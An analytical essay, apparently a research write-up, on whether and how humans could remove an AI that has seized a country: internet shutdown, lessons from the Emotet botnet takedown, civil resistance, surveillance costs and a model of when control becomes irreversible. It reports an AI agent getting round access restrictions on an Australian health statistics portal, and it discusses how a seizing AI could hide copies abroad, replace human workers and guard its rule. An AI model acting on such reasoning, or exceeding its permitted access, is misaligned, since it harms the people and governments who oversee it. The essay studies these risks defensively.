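Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet. The United States might find it easiest to attack the domain name system, the directory that converts website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters there. Most lookups would probably fail after a day. But the directory exists mainly for human convenience, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

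The second way is to make the largest network providers withdraw the routes that carry traffic, which would make most of the internet unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up its own routes. The third is to physically disconnect cables and exchange points. There are more than 1,500 active exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would still carry some. After using any of these methods, people would still have to find and delete the AI's copies, and they couldn't use the internet to coordinate.

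The third option is to fight the AI with other software. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and take up computing power the rogue AI would otherwise use. Another, hunter/killer AI, would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer worries that people might be unable to control a hunter with enough freedom to win. But people could give the hunter entire data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power one machine at a time. That advantage would be much smaller against an AI that had seized a country and its data centres.

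Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable. He recommends planning with other countries in advance, since many local actions by prepared governments could do more than one desperate global action. His pessimism is well founded for the case he studied, which is close to the worst one. He excluded local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, and he left out missile strikes on power and computing facilities because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. These are the obvious options against an AI confined to one country. He also says that where people can identify specific targets, less destructive responses would probably be better.

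The seizure could also take away some of the tools he describes. If the AI had seized the United States, it would control the country he expects to act, along with its nuclear weapons and the nine root server operators.

### What happened when police evicted Emotet

Police forces have already tried to remove hostile software from computers around the world. One target was Emotet, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely) whose operators sold access to other gangs. Trend Micro's *Emotet One Month After the Takedown* cites a US Justice Department figure of more than 1.6 million victim machines.

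According to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*, Britain's National Crime Agency spent nearly two years working with other countries to map the Emotet botnet. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how authorities from eight countries took control of its several hundred servers in January 2021 and shut it down from the inside. They redirected the infected computers to police-controlled servers. NetSec.News reports that the police also arrested two people they believed had important roles in running the network. On 25 April, the police used their control of the network to uninstall Emotet from the infected machines.

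Emotet returned on 15 November, according to Duncan's own observations in *Emotet Returns* (2021). Another botnet, TrickBot, was installing new versions of it on computers TrickBot had already infected. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) notes that the new network was still small and not yet sending spam. The operation had therefore achieved a lot, since it had kept one of the world's largest botnets out of action for almost ten months and the operators had to start again with new servers.

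Emotet could return because the police had removed it from victims' computers without catching everyone who could rebuild it, and because its operators had a partner whose network still worked. An AI that had lost control of a country could return in a similar way if one copy survived abroad and another AI or a sympathetic government gave it hardware. Evicting the AI would have reversed the seizure, but people would have to keep guarding against its return.

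Emotet was in some respects an easy opponent for the police. It did not understand what investigators were doing, and its operators had no army to protect its servers. A capable AI might notice two years of mapping and move elsewhere. But Emotet could run on an ordinary office computer, while an advanced AI needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity. This limits where working copies can be hidden, though a copy that isn't running needs only disk space.

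The chance of finding every copy of an AI falls sharply as the number of hiding places grows. Suppose searchers have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding the copy at any given site, independently of the others. Their chance of finding every copy is about 90 per cent if there are 20 sites, but less than 1 per cent if there are 1,000. An AI's spread to other countries could therefore be a turning point even if it gained no territory there.

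### What a stalemate would leave to humans

A conflict between states and an AI might end without a winner. The AI might have so many backups that humans could not destroy them all without a drastic step, such as shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. It might also have weapons that would make further fighting too destructive. Humans might then agree to share power, for example by leaving the AI one country and some data centres in return for peace everywhere else.

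Such an agreement could save many lives, but it might not last. An AI with long-term goals that had taken power against people's wishes would still have a reason to want more, and the agreement would leave it able to pursue more. The same commitment problem makes agreements between rival AIs difficult. If the AI's technology improved faster than that of the states around it, states that could enforce the terms in the first year might be unable to by the tenth.

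Humans would be in a better position if the agreement limited what the AI could build and they could verify that it complied. A cap on the AI's chips would keep its growth closer to theirs, though they would have to find any hidden factories. Without such limits, a stalemate is better treated as a delay in the AI's consolidation than as a partial reversal. People in the seized country would have regained nothing. Their best hope would be that foreign states used the delay to get stronger.

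### Why civil resistance works against human rulers

Those people might also try to free themselves. A human ruler needs soldiers, officials and workers to arrest protesters, collect taxes and keep the trains running, and civil resistance works largely by persuading enough of them to stop. Strikes cut the government's income and interrupt services. Large crowds make soldiers more reluctant to shoot, since their own relatives may be there. Once some soldiers refuse, others can see that refusing has become less dangerous, as happened in Romania in 1989.

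The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has counted campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that just over half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns can attract many more participants, including people who would never fight, so they have connections to more of the people the ruler depends on.

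The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen, however. Since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent have succeeded, compared with only about 8 per cent of violent ones. Chenoweth thinks that governments have become better at dividing and discrediting movements, and that the movements have changed too. Recent campaigns have been smaller on average, and they have relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes and other noncooperation, which can deprive a ruler of something he needs.

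These rates would be a poor estimate of a population's chances against an AI. Like the coup counts, they leave out attempts that nobody dared to make. They also come entirely from cases in which rulers depended on human soldiers and workers. Even the lower rate since 2010 is therefore probably too high for an AI that does not depend on them.

### What automation would take away

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that rulers could stop depending on other people's cooperation. Today even a dictator needs some soldiers, officials and workers on his side, because military, administrative and economic power is spread among them. Advanced AI could replace all of them with systems loyal to one person or a small group. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, because the ruler could give the strikers' jobs to machines. He could also replace the people who had helped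 him seize power.

The report is about humans who use AI to seize power, but its reasoning applies at least as well to an AI that has seized power for itself. Such an AI would not need to demand loyal software from a supplier, since it could use copies of itself or design its own subordinates. Those subordinates might turn on it for their own reasons, but they would be much less likely than human conscripts to disobey orders because of personal ties to protesters.

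Forethought also describes a slower way people could lose influence. Governments that depend on oil revenue often become less accountable than those that depend on taxing their citizens, a pattern known as the resource curse. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might likewise lose its economic reason to keep citizens prosperous. If this happened before a seizure, the population would have less bargaining power when it needed to resist.

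The argument depends on AI far more capable than today's, including robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought acknowledges this, and adds that a coup would not require an automated army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. But a few battalions of robots could not run the railways, so an AI might seize a country well before it stopped needing the country's people.

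The order in which the AI replaced people would also matter. If it replaced electricians before soldiers, the remaining soldiers could still refuse to fire on the population. If it replaced soldiers first, it could use armed drones to force electricians to work. Forced workers still have some leverage, because they can work slowly or hide what they know, but they take much greater risks than strikers who expect the army to hold back. Forethought expects competition between militaries to put them under strong pressure to automate. It is therefore quite possible that the AI would replace soldiers while it still needed civilian workers, who would then lose the protection of soldiers' refusal to fire.

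### How long an AI would need human workers

The period in which an AI rules but still needs human labour is probably the population's best opportunity. It begins at the seizure and ends when machines can do all the work that keeps the AI running. Refusing to do that work would have effects at very different speeds:

| Work | What would happen if people stopped | How soon it would limit the AI |
|---|---|---|
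| Running power stations and the grid | Data centres would lose their supply once backup power ran out | Hours to weeks, depending on how much runs automatically |
| Repairing data centres and drones | Failed parts would stay broken | Weeks to months |
| Making advanced chips | The AI could not expand or replace worn-out hardware | A year or more |

These timings are rough guesses, but they show why cutting off electricity is the most powerful option and also the most painful. A strike that cut power to the data centres might also cut it to hospitals and water pumps. The AI could direct whatever power remained to itself, so the strikers' neighbours might run short before it did. It could also offer strikers high wages, threaten them, or spread false news that the strike had collapsed elsewhere.

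Estimates of how long this period would last vary widely, partly because few were intended to measure it. Vermeer effectively sets it at zero by assuming an AI that needs no human maintainers. *AI 2027* implies at most two to three years, from humans' last plausible chance of control at the end of 2027 to the killings of 2030. The AI may have stopped needing people before then, since its robot factories are already huge by the end of 2028.

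Forethought's report does not estimate how long an AI that seized power would depend on people, but it supports a longer range. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that many researchers and industry leaders found it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years. The AI it described could also do physical work through robots. If such AI arrived between 2030 and 2035, an AI that seized power in 2028 would depend on people for two to seven years. An AI that seized power after such robots were widespread might not depend on people at all.

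Cost is unlikely to extend the period much. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Todd (2025) that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, including its purchase price spread over its life, and that mass production could bring this below $1. An AI that feared strikes would probably pay even $18. The main constraints are whether robots can do the work and how quickly factories can make them.

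Suppose the AI needs work equal to that of a million full-time employees, and one robot can do four people's work because it hardly ever stops. The AI then needs 250,000 robots. If it starts with 10,000, reaching that number will take a little over four and a half years if the number doubles every year, or about 14 months if it doubles every three months. At the million robots a month that *AI 2027* describes for the end of 2028, it would take about a week.

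The last few jobs could take much longer to automate than the rest. If robots could do 95 per cent of the work that once needed a million people, the AI would still need 50,000, perhaps including specialists who maintain chip-making machines. A strike by them could be as damaging as a general strike would have been earlier. But 50,000 people are much easier to bribe or imprison than a million, and they might have little contact with everyone else. The population could therefore lose most of its leverage well before the AI stopped needing humans.

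Foreign states could help prolong the AI's dependence on human workers by refusing to export chips, robot parts or machine tools, which would slow the workers' replacement. The workers' resistance would then slow the AI's military growth. Together, the states and the workers might have a real chance of removing the AI even if neither could do it alone, but they would need to cooperate before the AI had enough factories to supply itself.

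### How late people might find out

People can use this period only if they know it has begun. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gathers power by being useful, so neither workers nor foreign governments see a reason to stop cooperating. People would notice an open seizure with drones over the capital within minutes, but they might not notice a gradual one for months.

One recent case gives a measured delay, although it involved only a small intrusion. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research on public medical spending got around the restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it gained access to aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact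 "relatively minor". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles the sequence that followed from press reports and OpenAI's own account:

- In mid-August, OpenAI discovered what the agent had done while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident.
- On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, OpenAI told the government in an email to a public inbox.
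- On 11 September, somebody at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, read the email.
- On 15 September, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security.
- On 22 September, the agency first contacted OpenAI for details.

About two thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why. OpenAI then waited almost four weeks to finish its inquiries, and later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The agency did not ask OpenAI a question until twelve days after the email.

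A government would almost certainly notice the loss of its army in less than 84 days. The portal was an old system with little of value in it, and both OpenAI and the agency would presumably have acted faster if patients' records or weapons had been involved. The case is more relevant to the preparations for a seizure than to the seizure itself, since those preparations might consist of many small intrusions that each looked unimportant. It also shows that there can be one delay before anyone discovers an intrusion and another before the right people act on it.

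Governments would need still more time to agree on who was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. A state that wrongly blamed a rival government could start a war with it. Once people understood that an AI was seizing power, they would have a stronger common interest than the sides in most civil wars, because nearly everyone would stand to lose. But if AI research were running 50 times faster than normal, an 84-day delay would give the AI about eleven and a half years' worth of progress.

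## Working out what guarding would cost

An AI that had replaced its human workers would still have to guard against them, its own copies and foreign states. If guarding took more than the AI could spare, its risk of being removed would stay high, and humans could wait for it to make a mistake. The most detailed case for low costs comes from Finnveden and colleagues, who argue that a regime could give every person on Earth a full-time AI watcher for a small fraction of what the economy produces. But at present prices, this would cost between most of the world's output and several times that output. A regime might, however, get by with far less watching, and it would not have to pay for permanent security all at once.

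### The argument that dominance is cheap to keep

The argument concerns a dominant institution, which Finnveden and colleagues define by three assumptions:

1. It has uncontested military and economic dominance.
2. It can produce any number of AI agents that stay loyal to its goals.
3. It will try to survive and keep its coercive power for as long as possible.

Loyal agents could do every job the institution depends on, so people could not seriously harm it by refusing to work. They would have to do something active, such as building a weapon, and a watcher might notice. A serious attempt to bring down the institution would probably take many such actions. If each of 20 steps had an independent 10 per cent chance of alerting a watcher, only about 12 per cent of plots would get through all 20 unnoticed. The institution could also learn from every lapse it discovered. Among outsiders, Finnveden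 and colleagues make an exception only for alien civilisations, which might be as powerful as the institution.

Of the three assumptions, the first most reduces the resources needed for guarding. An institution with uncontested dominance has no rival left to deter, so it no longer needs the kind of guarding that takes the most resources. Finnveden and colleagues state this assumption openly, claiming only that such an institution could last if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself.

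The main mistake in using the paper's result is applying it to an AI that holds one country and has foreign armies on its borders. Doing so assumes that the AI is already dominant in order to prove that dominance is cheap to keep. An AI in that position would first have to pay to become dominant, and the estimated cost of watching people doesn't include that expense.

### What a watcher for every person would cost

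In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that together these chips could do between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is probably at least as many as a human brain does. They used this as the price of one human-level watcher. Watching everyone all the time would then cost

8 billion people × 8,760 hours a year × $10 ≈ $700 trillion a year,

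or about seven times what the world produced in 2022.

Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to drop. Computation has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade, and a decade of such declines would reduce the cost to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion. If world output is about $120 trillion a year, that range runs from about 2 per cent of it to nearly all of it. The cost would therefore be the "small fraction" they described only if the price fell at a rate near the top of the historical range or the economy grew much larger. They thought advanced AI could bring about both.

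So far, GPU rental prices have risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year contract for an H100, the A100's successor, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent during 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. By mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

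Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At that rated speed, one watcher needs between half an H100 and five of them, which cost between $1.38 and $13.85 an hour at the lower price. One watcher for each of 8 billion people would cost between $97 trillion and $970 trillion a year. The price of computation would have to fall by a factor of about 80 to 800 to bring that down to 1 per cent of present world output. At the historical rates, this would take between 8 and 37 years.

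These figures are based on a comparison with the human brain, and nobody knows how much computing a competent watcher would need. A system that mostly waited for something unusual to happen might need much less. The figures also leave out the cameras and the robots or police needed to act on what the watchers saw.

Even for an AI that had captured its chips and paid no rent, the rental price roughly measures what it would give up by using them for guarding, since they could do other work. The number of chips in existence is a harder limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were in operation, according to the same source. If all 16 million were used only to watch people, they could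 run between 3 and 32 million watchers, or at best one for every 250 people. If the stock kept tripling every year, there would be enough for one watcher per person in another five to seven years.

Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An AI that seized the United States might capture much of this, but one that seized almost any other country would start with a small share and have to buy or build the rest of what it needed.

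### How far selective watching lowers the bill

A regime could watch everyone part of the day or a few people all the time. The table uses the $2.74 price and the same range of computing power per watcher.

| People under watch | H100s or equivalent | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world, constantly | 4 to 40 billion | $97 to $970 trillion |
| Everyone in the world, five minutes a day | 14 to 140 million | $0.3 to $3.4 trillion |
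| One person in 1,000 worldwide, constantly | 4 to 40 million | $97 to $970 billion |
| Everyone in a country of 50 million, constantly | 25 to 250 million | $0.6 to $6 trillion |
| One person in 1,000 in that country, constantly | 25,000 to 250,000 | $0.6 to $6 billion |

Constantly watching everyone in a medium-sized country would take more chips than the whole world was running at the end of 2025. Watching one person in 1,000 there would take one or two large data centres.

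Watching only some people costs less but misses more plots. If the regime chose one person in 1,000 to watch at random, a plot by ten people would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including someone under watch. Selective watching is useful only to a regime that has a good idea of who is dangerous, and a regime that has just taken over may know little about the people it rules.

All these figures count only humans. An AI would also have to check the loyalty of its own copies, and it might have millions of them.

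### Controlling weapons and escape routes

Finnveden and colleagues don't think a dominant institution would need to watch everyone. They suggest, more tentatively than in their main argument, that it could concentrate on two dangers. One is that somebody gains enough military power to threaten it. The other is that somebody leaves its territory and builds a rival civilisation elsewhere, which for a world government means in space.

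Guarding against armed resistance or destruction should take far fewer resources. An opponent resisting a dominant institution by force would have to build up an arsenal, which would be hard to hide. An opponent trying to destroy it would have to destroy every copy of everything the institution needed, all over the world. Preventing destruction on that scale might still require a lot of surveillance, but Finnveden and colleagues observe that any civilisation that wants to survive would need it, whoever ruled.

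They also think that the institution, unlike human dictatorships, probably would not have to suppress ideas. If its guards are loyal, it matters little what everyone else believes. They allow for exceptions, such as an argument that could change the guards' goals.

Their main uncertainty is about cyberattack. A centralised regime might run on so few systems that one flaw could cause trouble everywhere, while in a more divided world the damage would be local. Using one set of software to run a country's surveillance, drones and power grid is the cheapest way to guard it, but could also make the country easier to disable. A regime could reduce this risk by running several independent systems, but it would have to pay for each one and make sure that none turned against the others.

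An AI that holds one country gets much less from this cheaper option. It might keep heavy weapons away from its own population at modest cost, but foreign governments already have such weapons and are outside its reach. On the two points that Finnveden and colleagues say matter most, it would start in the position that a dominant institution tries to prevent.

### What humans already spend on guards

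Human societies have long devoted a good deal of work to guarding, which the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev call guard labour. According to a 2014 Santa Fe Institute summary of their work, guard labour's share of the American labour force had risen fivefold since 1890 and was higher than in any other advanced industrial country.

The measured share of guard labor depends heavily on the definition. Quartz's *Is US inequality shown by the number of people who earn their living guarding other people's stuff?* reports that Bowles and Jayadev counted 5.2 million Americans in 2011 as guards, members of the armed forces or weapons makers. That is about 3 per cent of the labor force. Quartz objects that their figures for guards cover all "protective services", including firefighters and animal-control officers, and that only about a third of this group are private security guards. Petach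 and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, define guard labor much more widely, to include occupations devoted to getting work out of other people. On that definition, the share rose from 19.5 per cent in 1950 to 29.4 per cent in 2017.

An economy can spend several per cent of its effort on guarding for decades and still grow, so a holder of seized control that spent a similar share would be unlikely to collapse under the burden. The comparison supports little more than that, because most of this guarding protects shops, offices and borders, and a country would need much of it under any ruler.

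Giving every person a constant human watcher would take slightly more than four full-time guards per person, working in shifts. That is about 4,200 guards for every 1,000 people, about 200 times the level of security forces that Quinlivan gives for Northern Ireland during its conflict. No human regime has come close to this, so we can't learn from history how a population would behave under such a watch.

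### Buying stability in instalments

The totals so far are for complete coverage, which a holder doesn't need on the first day. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could begin by investing only enough to expect to last a few decades. It could use those decades to extend its expected life to a few hundred years, and so on. By then it would know more about how to build stable AI. It could also put off deciding exactly which goals to make permanent.

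The philosopher William MacAskill develops this idea in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) under the name "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines a world government that is very likely to last 10 years and uses that time to make another 20 years very likely, and then another 40. The government can keep extending its rule this way without ever having the means to guarantee it forever.

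High guarding costs would not necessarily prevent an AI from consolidating control, because at the outset it needs only enough resources to guard that control for the next period, not enough to guard it permanently. Suppose guarding takes 60 per cent of the AI's output in the first year, a share it could hardly sustain for long. If output doubles every year and the cost of guarding stays the same, the share falls below 4 per cent after four years.

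Securing control in instalments makes it permanent only if each stage is safer than the last. If every stage carries a 20 per cent risk of losing power, only about a third of holders survive the first five stages, which last 310 years in total, and all of them eventually lose power. A holder whose risk started at 20 per cent and halved at each stage would have the same chance of surviving the first stage, which lasts ten years, so surviving that long would not show whether a holder's risk was constant or falling.

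A holder is least able to pay for guarding early on. Finnveden and colleagues expect many of the costs to be largely fixed, such as setting up central enforcement and a system for continuously vetting important AIs. A new holder would have to pay these out of whatever it had captured. Once a regime has paid them, extra stability might be cheap, though Finnveden and colleagues warn that other factors could raise the cost of each further improvement. They also don't claim that stable institutions would be possible as soon as human-level AI exists, since developing AI with the right characteristics could take longer.

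Suppose an AI seizes a country of 50 million people, along with chips equivalent to 2 million H100s. If it used every chip for surveillance, it could watch between 1 and 8 per cent of the population. Even if it tripled its stock of chips every year, as the world did in 2025, it would need between two and four and a half years to cover everyone. It would also need chips to run its drones, manage the economy and keep up with foreign AI systems. In its first months it would therefore have to leave most people unwatched and rely on fear, confusion or people's hope that it would treat them well.

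MacAskill concludes that if a ruler can reach permanent control through a series of temporary stages, a takeover might become irreversible well before the means of permanent control exist. People who wait for signs of a perfect surveillance state before resisting could act years too late to reverse the takeover.

### Costs that money does not measure

Guarding would slow an AI's research, because a chip used to watch people can't be used for research at the same time. Suppose an AI is four months ahead of a foreign rival with equal computing power, and that each system's research speed is proportional to the computing power it spends on research. If the leader diverts a fifth of its chips to guarding, the rival catches up in 20 months. If it diverts half, the rival catches up in eight. The lost speed would matter little to a dominant institution, because it has no rival to race against.

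Checks on subordinates would slow the AI further, since research copies would have to wait for supervisors to approve their designs. Copies that could not talk freely to one another would find it harder to plot, but they would also repeat work and miss warnings. Human rulers have accepted weaker armies to protect themselves from coups, and an AI that divided its copies in the same way might also fight less effectively in a war.

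A regime could avoid many of these problems by giving up progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could do so while stagnating completely. But an AI with rivals abroad could not give up progress until it had defeated or outgrown them.

Guarding control would also mean giving up some trade. Foreign customers and researchers could make the AI richer, but each connection with them would give outsiders another way in. MacAskill adds that any dictatorship loses the gains that people with different moral views could make by trading with one another. For example, if one group cared most about Earth and another about distant galaxies, the first could let the second decide what happened in those galaxies in return for having its way on Earth. An AI that refused all such bargains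 to keep complete control would lose these gains too. How much it minded would depend on what it wanted, and an AI that valued control for its own sake might not regard them as a loss at all.

### Whether guarding gets cheaper as technology matures

MacAskill gives a reason to expect that stability will take fewer resources to maintain in the long run. New technology has often helped others overthrow rulers, but this can't continue forever if there is a limit to what can be discovered. Society reaches what he calls technological maturity when it has discovered essentially everything it can. After that, no new invention could threaten the ruler. Discoveries might slow down well before then, and better prediction would help a ruler avoid mistakes and prepare for floods or epidemics.

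He even suggests that surveillance might become unnecessary. Most of the population in such a future would probably be AI systems, and a ruler could design them to approve of its rule. A ruler that was certain of their approval would have no reason to watch them, though it would still have reason to watch any living humans who remembered an earlier government.

The same account suggests that guarding control would be very demanding in the early years. MacAskill expects advanced AI to bring many major new technologies within years or decades. A new holder would have to guard against each of them as it appeared, including weapons that nobody had planned for. Reaching technological maturity would make this much easier, but in its first year the regime would face the fastest change in history.

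The economist Robin Hanson doubts much of the reasoning that control could be permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on Overcoming Bias of an earlier book by MacAskill, he argues that immortality gives a system neither power over others nor stable values. It is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly, and software that never dies still "rots". Hanson thinks MacAskill comes close to explaining how one power could take over everything only in the scenario where a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he is sceptical that this would happen.

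His point about rot suggests that guarding would always need some upkeep. Finnveden and colleagues would answer that an institution could keep restoring its agents from a trusted original. That seems a good answer if the world is stagnant, but it is less convincing if the world keeps changing, because the original would understand less and less of what it had to judge. Hanson's doubt about a sudden leap applies more narrowly once an AI has seized a country, because some kind of takeover has already happened. It is still a reason to doubt that the AI could go on to dominate everyone else, which would let it guard its control with few resources.

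In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible but calls it one of the weakest points in his series of essays about the coming century. Technology could remove many of the things that have unsettled past regimes, including death, generational turnover, and rulers' inability to see what is happening in their own countries. He thinks technology is least likely to remove competition between societies. Even a government with complete control at home could be attacked from outside.

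The falling chip prices in the surveillance calculation make it cheaper to control a population, but do little to reduce the cost of holding off an equally strong rival. A regime can watch the same number of people for less money because the people don't become harder to watch at the same rate. But cheaper chips help a foreign rival just as much. If both sides can afford ten times as many drones, neither is any safer, and each may have to buy them all to avoid falling behind.

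Karnofsky gives three reasons why this competition might nevertheless end. The first society to automate research could turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries and overpower the rest. The major powers could divide up the galaxy and commit to leaving one another alone. Or settlements in space might be so much easier to defend than to attack that nobody would try. He is "far from confident" in his thinking about this.

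Only the first of these would turn the holder of one country into a dominant institution. Under the other two, the AI might keep what it had seized with little effort, because nobody would think it worth attacking. People in the seized country would then have little hope of rescue, but human governments elsewhere could survive alongside the AI.

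## Estimating when control stops being reversible

The prospects of people in a seized country depend on how fast the holder's hazard of removal falls and on who would replace it. A small model can turn guesses about both into a date when control stops being reversible. All the inputs below are invented, so the dates are not forecasts and only illustrate how the result changes with the guesses.

### A model with a falling hazard

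The model works as follows:

1. At the seizure, the hazard of removal is *h*₀ a year. It then falls at a steady rate *k*, so after *t* years it is *h*₀·exp(−*kt*).
2. The hazard from time *t* onwards adds up to (*h*₀/*k*)·exp(−*kt*).
3. The chance that somebody ever removes a holder who is still in control at time *t* is therefore *R*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−(*h*₀/*k*)·exp(−*kt*)).
4. A share *q* of successful challenges returns power to humans, and the first success settles the matter. Humans' chance of regaining control is then *q*·*R*(*t*).
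5. The point of no return is the time when this chance drops below 5 per cent.

Let *h*₀ be 0.5 a year. If the hazard stayed at that level, about 39 per cent of holders would fall in their first year. This assumption favours the challengers. Syria's fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970 average about 0.7 a year, and few countries have been so unstable for so long.

| How fast the hazard halves | Share of removals that restore human rule (*q*) | Humans' chance at the seizure | Point of no return |
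|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 1 | 51% | 3.8 years after the seizure |
| Every year | 0.2 | 10% | 1.3 years after |
| Every month | 1 | 5.8% | About a week after |
| Every month | 0.2 | 1.2% | At the seizure or before it |
| Never | 1 | 100% | Never |
| Never | 0.2 | 20% | Never |

In the first row, the total future hazard is 0.72, which gives a 51 per cent chance that somebody removes the holder. After 3.8 years, the remaining hazard is only 0.05. If the hazard halves every month, the total from the first day onward is 0.06, so humans have little chance of regaining control even if every successful challenger is on their side. If the hazard is constant, somebody eventually removes the holder, and humans' chance stays equal to *q* for as long as the holder lasts.

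### Which input matters most

Solving the model for the point of no return gives

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*h*₀ / (−*k* × ln(1 − 0.05/*q*))].

Doubling the starting hazard delays the point of no return by exactly one halving time. In the first row, a starting hazard of 1 a year instead of 0.5 would put that point at 4.8 years. If the hazard halves every month, doubling its starting value gives humans only one more month.

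The rate at which the hazard declines has a larger effect. With *q* at 1, the point of no return comes after 1.4 years if the hazard halves every six months, and after 9.6 years if it halves every two years. Quadrupling the halving time therefore makes the period of reversibility almost seven times as long.

Halving *q* from 1 to 0.5 brings the date forward from 3.8 to 2.8 years, about the same effect as halving the starting hazard. But *q*, the share of successful challenges that would restore human rule, also limits the chance that human rule is ever restored. If *q* is below one in twenty, the takeover was never reversible by this standard, however high the starting hazard.

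*q* would probably fall over time as well, because strikes become less effective once robots do the work, while a rival AI may stay dangerous for longer. Suppose the hazard of challenges that would restore human rule starts at 0.1 a year and halves every six months, and the hazard of all other challenges starts at 0.4 a year and halves every year. At the seizure, one challenge in five would still restore human rule, as in the second row. But humans' chance of regaining control starts at 5.8 per cent instead of 10, and the point of no return comes after about six weeks instead of 1.3 years.

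Different evidence helps estimate each input. The historical record of how often new rulers fall is most useful for the starting hazard, although human insiders removed most of those who fell. Experiments on how AI copies treat one another could eventually help too.

How fast the hazard declines depends on how quickly an AI could replace human workers, vet its subordinates and build weapons, and history provides little evidence on any of these. Suppose, as a guess, that the hazard was inversely proportional to the holder's stock of chips, and that the stock tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025. The hazard would then halve about every seven and a half months. The point of no return would come after two years if every removal helped humans, and after five months if one in five did.

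To estimate *q*, a forecaster needs to know who the challengers are and whom they answer to. About a quarter of the removals in Svolik's data came from outside the regime, which is close to the table's 0.2 only by coincidence. For an AI, *q* might be near 1 if its only serious rival were a system that humans could still switch off, and close to zero if its only serious rivals were its own copies.

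### Why the date of takeover may come before the seizure

All these dates are measured from the seizure, which may be the wrong starting point. *The date of AI Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that forecasts should target the day when people working to reduce the risk from AI can no longer significantly reduce it. That day could come years before any AI gives orders to humans. The philosopher Toby Ord had made a similar point about existential risks in general, that people should focus on when they can still act rather than when the disaster happens.

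Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a company has a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to. Those AIs might need years to conquer the world, but the outcome would be settled before then. In the second, weaker AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians can't slow them down or keep them out of powerful positions. In the third, AI isn't good at much except persuasion, and political factions have used it so heavily that no government will take the risk seriously.

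In none of these examples has a seizure happened by the time the point of no return arrives. The examples also concern how much influence a particular group of people has left, while the model concerns the chance that humans end up in control. The people in the first example might have no influence left, yet humans could still end up in control by luck if the AI that seized power turned out to be bad at holding it. Kokotajlo's date is more useful for deciding what to do now, and the model's is more useful for judging a seizure that has already happened.

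Kokotajlo adds that influence might fade over several years, and might already have started to. EleutherAI, a research group, quantified a decline of this kind in *Dynamical Models of AI Governability*. Its model divides the AI labour that builds new AI into cooperative work, which makes later systems easier to oversee, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee. Each tends to produce more of its own kind, but some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems.

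On the model's central estimates, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25 per cent of the total, well above EleutherAI's somewhat arbitrary high-risk threshold of 10 per cent. In the median failing case, the uncooperative share passes 20 per cent about 1.4 years after AI labour comes to contribute as much to AI development as human labour does. In the fastest cases, this takes five months. The AIs don't gain control through any single event. The estimates are very uncertain. Halving the rate of accidental production would bring the uncooperative share just under 10 per cent, and the model treats all misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, which EleutherAI says isn't true today.

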